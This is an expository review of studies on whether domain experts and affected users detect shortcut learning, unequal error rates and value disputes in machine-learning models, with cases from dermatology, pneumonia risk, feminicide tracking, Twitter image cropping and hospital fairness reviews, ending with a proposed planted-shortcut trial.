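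## Do experts and affected people find shortcuts that developers miss?

None of the studies below compared teams that included outsiders with teams that did not. At best, they show that an expert or a user noticed a fault in a working model, but not that its developers would have missed it. Only some of these faults are shortcuts. Others are unequal error rates or disagreements about values that no test can settle.

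### Dermatologists and redrawn moles

The most direct evidence comes from *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an audit of five classifiers that judge whether a mole or other skin lesion is cancerous. As in DeGrave's earlier study of COVID-19 detectors, a second network redrew each picture, this time to make a classifier rate the lesion as more or less likely to be cancerous. Dermatologists then compared the redrawn pictures and described the differences in medical terms.

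Some of the changes were to features a dermatologist would look for, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the whole photograph. These are probably shortcuts, since colour balance depends partly on the camera and lighting. However, a redrawn picture can change several things at once, so each suspected cue needs a separate test.

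The dermatologists mainly contributed judgement. Most people can see that a photograph has become redder, but it takes training to say which changes inside a lesion are signs of melanoma. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes the aim as separating the features that dermatologists consider clinically significant from the rest. The journal version of the study, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), concentrates on telling melanomas from harmless lookalikes, where significant features are hardest to separate from the others. But no group of developers described the same pictures without a dermatologist, so we can't say how many of the suspicious cues developers would have found on their own.

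### How researchers found the asthma rule

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a popular example of experts catching a dangerous error. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another method produced written rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death.

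The rule reflected the aggressive care that patients with asthma received, and the researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for this pattern, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from 14,199 of the patients with a model that people could read. If $p$ is a patient's predicted risk of death, the model is

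$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one fact about the patient, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts. Adding one point to the score of a patient with a 10% risk raises the risk to about 23%. A doctor who disagrees with a curve can redraw or delete it. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression and the less readable methods it was compared with.

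The asthma pattern was there again, along with two others that the 1990s team hadn't recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended investigating this before changing the model.

These patterns were dangerous in a model meant to decide who needs a hospital bed, though the fault may have been the wrong target, as Tal argues, rather than a shortcut. The case is also better evidence for readable models than for outside experts. The original team missed two of the three patterns, which were noticed only once someone could see them on a graph. Judging the graphs still required medical knowledge, but many people without any would question a rule that asthma protects against dying of pneumonia.

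Expert knowledge was less useful for building the model. Doctors in the original project had divided measurements such as age into medically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues used those ranges instead of letting the model learn its own curves, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

Experts with different jobs may also disagree about whether to correct the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the uncorrected model would work well for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, so its experts could reasonably keep the asthma rule.

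### When nobody knows what to look for

Neither of these examples shows how often such methods fail. To measure that, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts to training images, ranging from a visible tag to a blurred background, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested heat maps, concept methods (which measure how strongly a model responds to an idea the user supplies) and methods that list the training examples that most influenced an answer.

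The researchers tested whether an explanation would alert someone who didn't know what the artefact was. For one measure, they took ordinary images without the artefact and compared the explanations from a model that relied on it with those from a normal model. If the two look alike, a user has no reason to be suspicious. By this standard the explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as the blur. Heat maps could also make a model appear to rely on an artefact when it didn't.

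Experts can't be relied on to notice a shortcut by looking at a few explanations. Someone has to think of a concept before a concept method can test for it. A heat map centred on a mole may reassure a dermatologist even though the model is responding to the blur around the mole.

The finding doesn't contradict the dermatology audit, because Adebayo and colleagues did not test redrawn pictures. A heat map can't easily show that a whole photograph is too yellow, while a redrawn photograph can show it by being less yellow. But nobody had planted shortcuts in the five skin classifiers, so the audit can't show how many shortcuts the dermatologists missed.

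### Physicians and a wrong AI label

Experts could also find faults while using a model by noticing that its answers don't match what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

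The recovery rates in the table are calculated from the average share of patients treated.

| Drug and AI label | Patients treated | Expected recoveries | Physicians' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 48% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

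In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the label seem correct. Patients labelled highly sensitive recovered more often because the physicians gave them the drug more often. A physician could discover the mistake only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. The asthma data had a similar problem, since the care patients received had changed the outcomes the models learned from.

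The physicians' mistakes in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Both groups recovered at the same rate, yet the physicians still thought the drug worked better for patients with the favourable label. They also thought the drug worked, although it had no effect. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public.

The physicians may have had good reasons to trust the label. Hospitals train doctors to follow tested protocols, and nothing in the instructions indicated that the AI system was experimental. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't fully distinguish bias from sensible deference. Because the disease was invented, the physicians also couldn't use the medical knowledge that makes an expert's opinion valuable. Nobody asked them to look for a shortcut, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well a radiographer would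 do in an audit. But they suggest that a hospital shouldn't count on busy doctors to discover a faulty model just by using it.

Doctors may be harder to mislead when they know the disease. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which people made diagnoses with AI advice. When the advice was wrong but came with a fluent explanation, physicians' accuracy held steady, while other participants' accuracy fell by as much as about 21%. Medical students were more likely than experienced doctors to accept the wrong advice, which suggests that practice matters as well as knowledge. Finding a shortcut also requires working out which cue produced the wrong answer, which is harder than rejecting the answer.

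### Activists who record the killing of women

Some of the best evidence about users comes from groups that record feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Official records are often incomplete, so activists search the news for cases and spend much of their time reading about other violent crimes. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) describes a tool that researchers and activists designed together to find relevant articles and send them by email. An earlier paper, *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022), presents the same project.

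On the ordinary test, the English version classified 84.8% of articles correctly. Seven groups then tried the tool for two months in 2021. A group that records all such killings in the United States found it very useful. But the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which records missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people (a term for some Indigenous gender identities), received almost nothing relevant. An activist there said that the tool was making the work take longer. The African American Policy Forum, which records police violence against Black women, also received almost nothing relevant.

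The users had found an unequal error rate that the overall score did not show. The researchers then added articles from the two groups' records as positive examples. The new model for the Policy Forum still returned mostly the wrong stories, such as stories about police violence against Black men or about police officers investigating someone else's crime.

Suresh suspects that the training data caused the problem. The positive examples described police killings of Black women, while most of the negative examples described other kinds of crime. A model could separate them by detecting police violence, without learning anything about the victim. This would be a shortcut much like position in the stars and moons example, but the researchers did not confirm it by editing the articles.

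To fix this, they added negative examples that differed from the positive ones in only one important respect, such as police killings of Black men. They also trained one classifier to detect police violence and another to detect women victims, and multiplied the two probabilities. In validation, 99% of the 100 highest-scoring articles were relevant, but on live news 12 out of 37 were. For the Sovereign Bodies Institute, the figures were 97% in validation and 10 out of 20 on live news.

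Much of this drop occurred because relevant articles made up a third of the Policy Forum's dataset but are very rare in the news, so even a good classifier will return many false alarms. The researchers then added 30 of the false alarms from live news to the data and retrained the model. They saw fewer new false alarms in use, but the model's main validation score fell by 6%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have kept the earlier version.

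The activists noticed the original failure and supplied examples that helped to correct it. The researchers worked out the probable cause and found the later failures by monitoring live results. Some supporters of participation have a larger role than this in mind for affected people, but the project might have stopped at 84.8% without the activists' help.

It is also hard to say who counted as an outsider. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers and activists worked together to label news coverage of feminicide. One of the paper's six authors had been recording cases in Uruguay for more than ten years. She would be hard to assign to either group in a trial that compared "developers" with "affected people".

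### Twitter's image cropping and other user-led audits

Users can find faults without being asked. Twitter checked its automatic image crop for racial bias before launching it and found none. But in September 2020, people on Twitter noticed that when a picture was too tall for the preview, the crop often seemed to choose a white face over a Black one. They posted test pictures with the faces in different positions.

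Twitter's researchers then tested the automatic crop on pairs of faces, and in 2021 reported a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% difference in favour of women. This confirmed the disparity users had noticed, though the most widely shared pictures had made it look larger. Twitter stopped using the automatic crop for most pictures.

The users had found unequal treatment but not the cue behind it. Twitter later offered prizes for finding further problems, and the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, edited computer-generated faces and measured how the cropping model's scores changed. It gave higher scores to faces that were slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. This is good evidence of what the model used, but it came from a computer scientist outside the company. The pattern may not have been a shortcut. The model was trained on records of where people look in pictures,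 so it may have reproduced their preferences accurately, in which case the objection is to what it was trained to predict.

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) call such investigations "everyday" audits in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. Someone notices a problem in normal use, others join in and test possible explanations, and public pressure may lead to a correction. The researchers studied known cases, which tend to be those that attracted attention. Nobody knows how many faults users overlooked, or how many of their suspicions were wrong.

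In *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), seventeen people without technical training audited Perspective, a Google system that scores how toxic a comment is. Each person rated a small number of comments, and software predicted how they would rate many more, so they could look for topics where Perspective's scores differed from their predicted ratings. The participants found problems that experts had already reported, and some that had received less attention, such as Perspective's tendency to penalise slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

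A model that flags every use of a slur, whoever is speaking, could well be using a shortcut by judging the comment on one word instead of its meaning. But the participants measured disagreement with their own opinions, and people disagree about which comments are toxic, so the audit mixed possible shortcuts with disputes about values. Someone would have to change the context while keeping the slur, and check whether the score changed, to separate the two.

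### Complaints as a way of finding failures

Many developers already depend on users to find faults, though in a less organised way. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Zeno*, interviewed 18 people who build or manage machine-learning systems. All 18 said they tried to improve average scores but also checked real uses, because a model that did well on the test could still perform poorly in a product. In 12 of the 18 teams, customer-service staff passed users' complaints to the engineers.

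The complaints were hard to use because most described a single failure or described the problem only in general terms, and the engineers often struggled to reproduce it. A complaint that a voice assistant "doesn't understand me", for example, could be about an accent, a microphone or a noisy kitchen. To get complaints that developers could check, one team had set up an internal website where anyone could enter an input and the answer they expected. The team tested every new model on these entries.

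Cabrera and colleagues also found that 11 of the 18 made up their own inputs to look for failures, while ten built special test sets to measure how common a suspected failure was. Eight did no systematic testing but wanted to. The interviews don't show what share of faults users reported, and a small sample recruited partly through personal contacts couldn't establish that share. Users are also more likely to complain about failures they can see, and a patient whose X-ray a model wrongly clears may never learn that a model was used.

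### Eleven groups at Stanford

A hospital can ask people about possible failures before it starts using a model. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reports on three such reviews at Stanford Health Care. One tool was meant to reduce unnecessary blood tests, another to detect a rare thickening of the heart muscle, and the third to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. The reviewers interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers, and asked whether some people were more likely than others to be harmed.

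The interviews produced a list of 11 groups, including patients on dialysis, patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots, people who speak little English, and people with unstable housing. Most would be easy to miss in a standard fairness check. Of 73 published studies of fairness in healthcare AI, 90% compared demographic groups such as sexes or races, only 5% looked at factors such as the scanner or hospital, and none looked at patients with limited English.

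The reviewers raised concerns about the 11 groups but did not measure whether the tools made more mistakes for them. Some of the concerns were not about the model's accuracy. For example, a patient who can't read the discharge instructions may return to hospital even if the model predicts this accurately.

Developers raised four of the 11 groups, including the one that most resembles a shortcut. When a particular wave on a heart recording is upside down, it can point to the heart disease in someone of northern European ancestry but be completely normal in a young Black athlete. A model that had learned from too few such athletes might treat the upside-down wave as a sign of disease in everyone. Another developer, who worked on the readmission tool, said that earlier versions had done worse for some patients, including those with diabetes or mental illness. This was the closest thing in the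 interviews to a measured failure.

Clinicians contributed four of the groups, all involving treatments or conditions that can make blood tests change quickly. One explained that a stable result means less if a patient has just restarted a drug after internal bleeding. A developer could test this straight away by checking the tool on patients whose medication had recently changed. The concern that the readmission tool had learned mostly from people already treated at Stanford came from patients.

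Mahamadou and colleagues think it is better to start with interviews than to wait for complaints. They quote an engineer from an earlier study who expected to learn about unfairness only "if someone raises hell online". They also recommend that clinicians supervise AI tools to catch errors caused by shortcuts, but experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that this will work poorly unless clinicians have a reason to doubt the tool and a way to check it.

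### Letting the public choose among 16,352 models

Some choices about a model are not errors that anyone could find. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (2025), Simson, Draxler and colleagues asked 517 members of the public to make such choices for a model that predicts whether someone in the United States has public health insurance. Most participants came through a music website, where the study also included a game of spotting AI-generated songs.

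Four of the questions were about building the model. Participants chose which racial groups' data to include (511 combinations), whether the model could use race and sex (4 options), how to record income (4) and whether the model should be simple or complex (2). These choices give 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models, and the researchers trained them all. Other questions were about how to test the model.

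About half of the participants chose to keep data from every racial group. Researchers did so less often in an earlier review of 59 studies that used a well-known criminal-justice dataset, where 38 studies had left some groups out. The model most popular with participants also came close to the best available balance between accuracy and equal error rates.

The second most popular choice was to keep only the data from white people. Participants were also more likely to include a group if they belonged to it. When they had to choose between two definitions of fairness, they split almost evenly. Simson and colleagues say developers should treat such votes with caution.

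The study measured people's preferences, and most participants had no personal stake in the result. It wasn't designed to find shortcuts and found none. Still, the preferences could affect shortcuts indirectly. A vote can make a decision more legitimate, but if it leads developers to leave a group out of the training data, they may remove the examples that would have contradicted a misleading cue. If they also leave the group out of the test, they won't see the errors.

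### A trial of stakeholder input

The planted-shortcut experiment proposed for testing narrow specifications could also measure what stakeholders add. This version would use ten planted shortcuts and ten decoys, which are predictive cues that the model ignores.

Every team would start with three developers. The researchers would then randomly assign each team either two more developers or a radiographer and a patient. If the other teams didn't get extra developers, a mixed team might find more shortcuts simply because it had five people instead of three.

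The choice of cues could easily decide the result. Developers would probably plant marks and noise patterns, which other developers know how to find. Radiographers might plant signs of a portable scanner or an unusual way of positioning very ill patients. The trial should include both kinds, and a few cues that no human can see, and report the results for each kind separately. The people who choose the cues should have no contact with the teams.

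The researchers should report false alarms separately, because a team that reports everything as a shortcut will find all the real ones. Suppose the developers find five of the ten shortcuts and wrongly name one decoy, while the mixed team finds seven and wrongly names four. Only 64% of the mixed team's reports are correct, compared with 83% of the developers'. Which result is better depends on how much work it takes to investigate each false alarm and how much harm a missed shortcut could do.

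The researchers should also record who first suggested each cue and what the team did about it. If a radiographer mentions portable scanners in the first hour and nobody tests the idea, the final score will make the radiographer look useless when the team was at fault. A third set of teams could receive written comments from radiographers and patients without meeting them. These comments would resemble the complaints that many companies rely on now, and the results would show how much developers lose when they can't ask follow-up questions.
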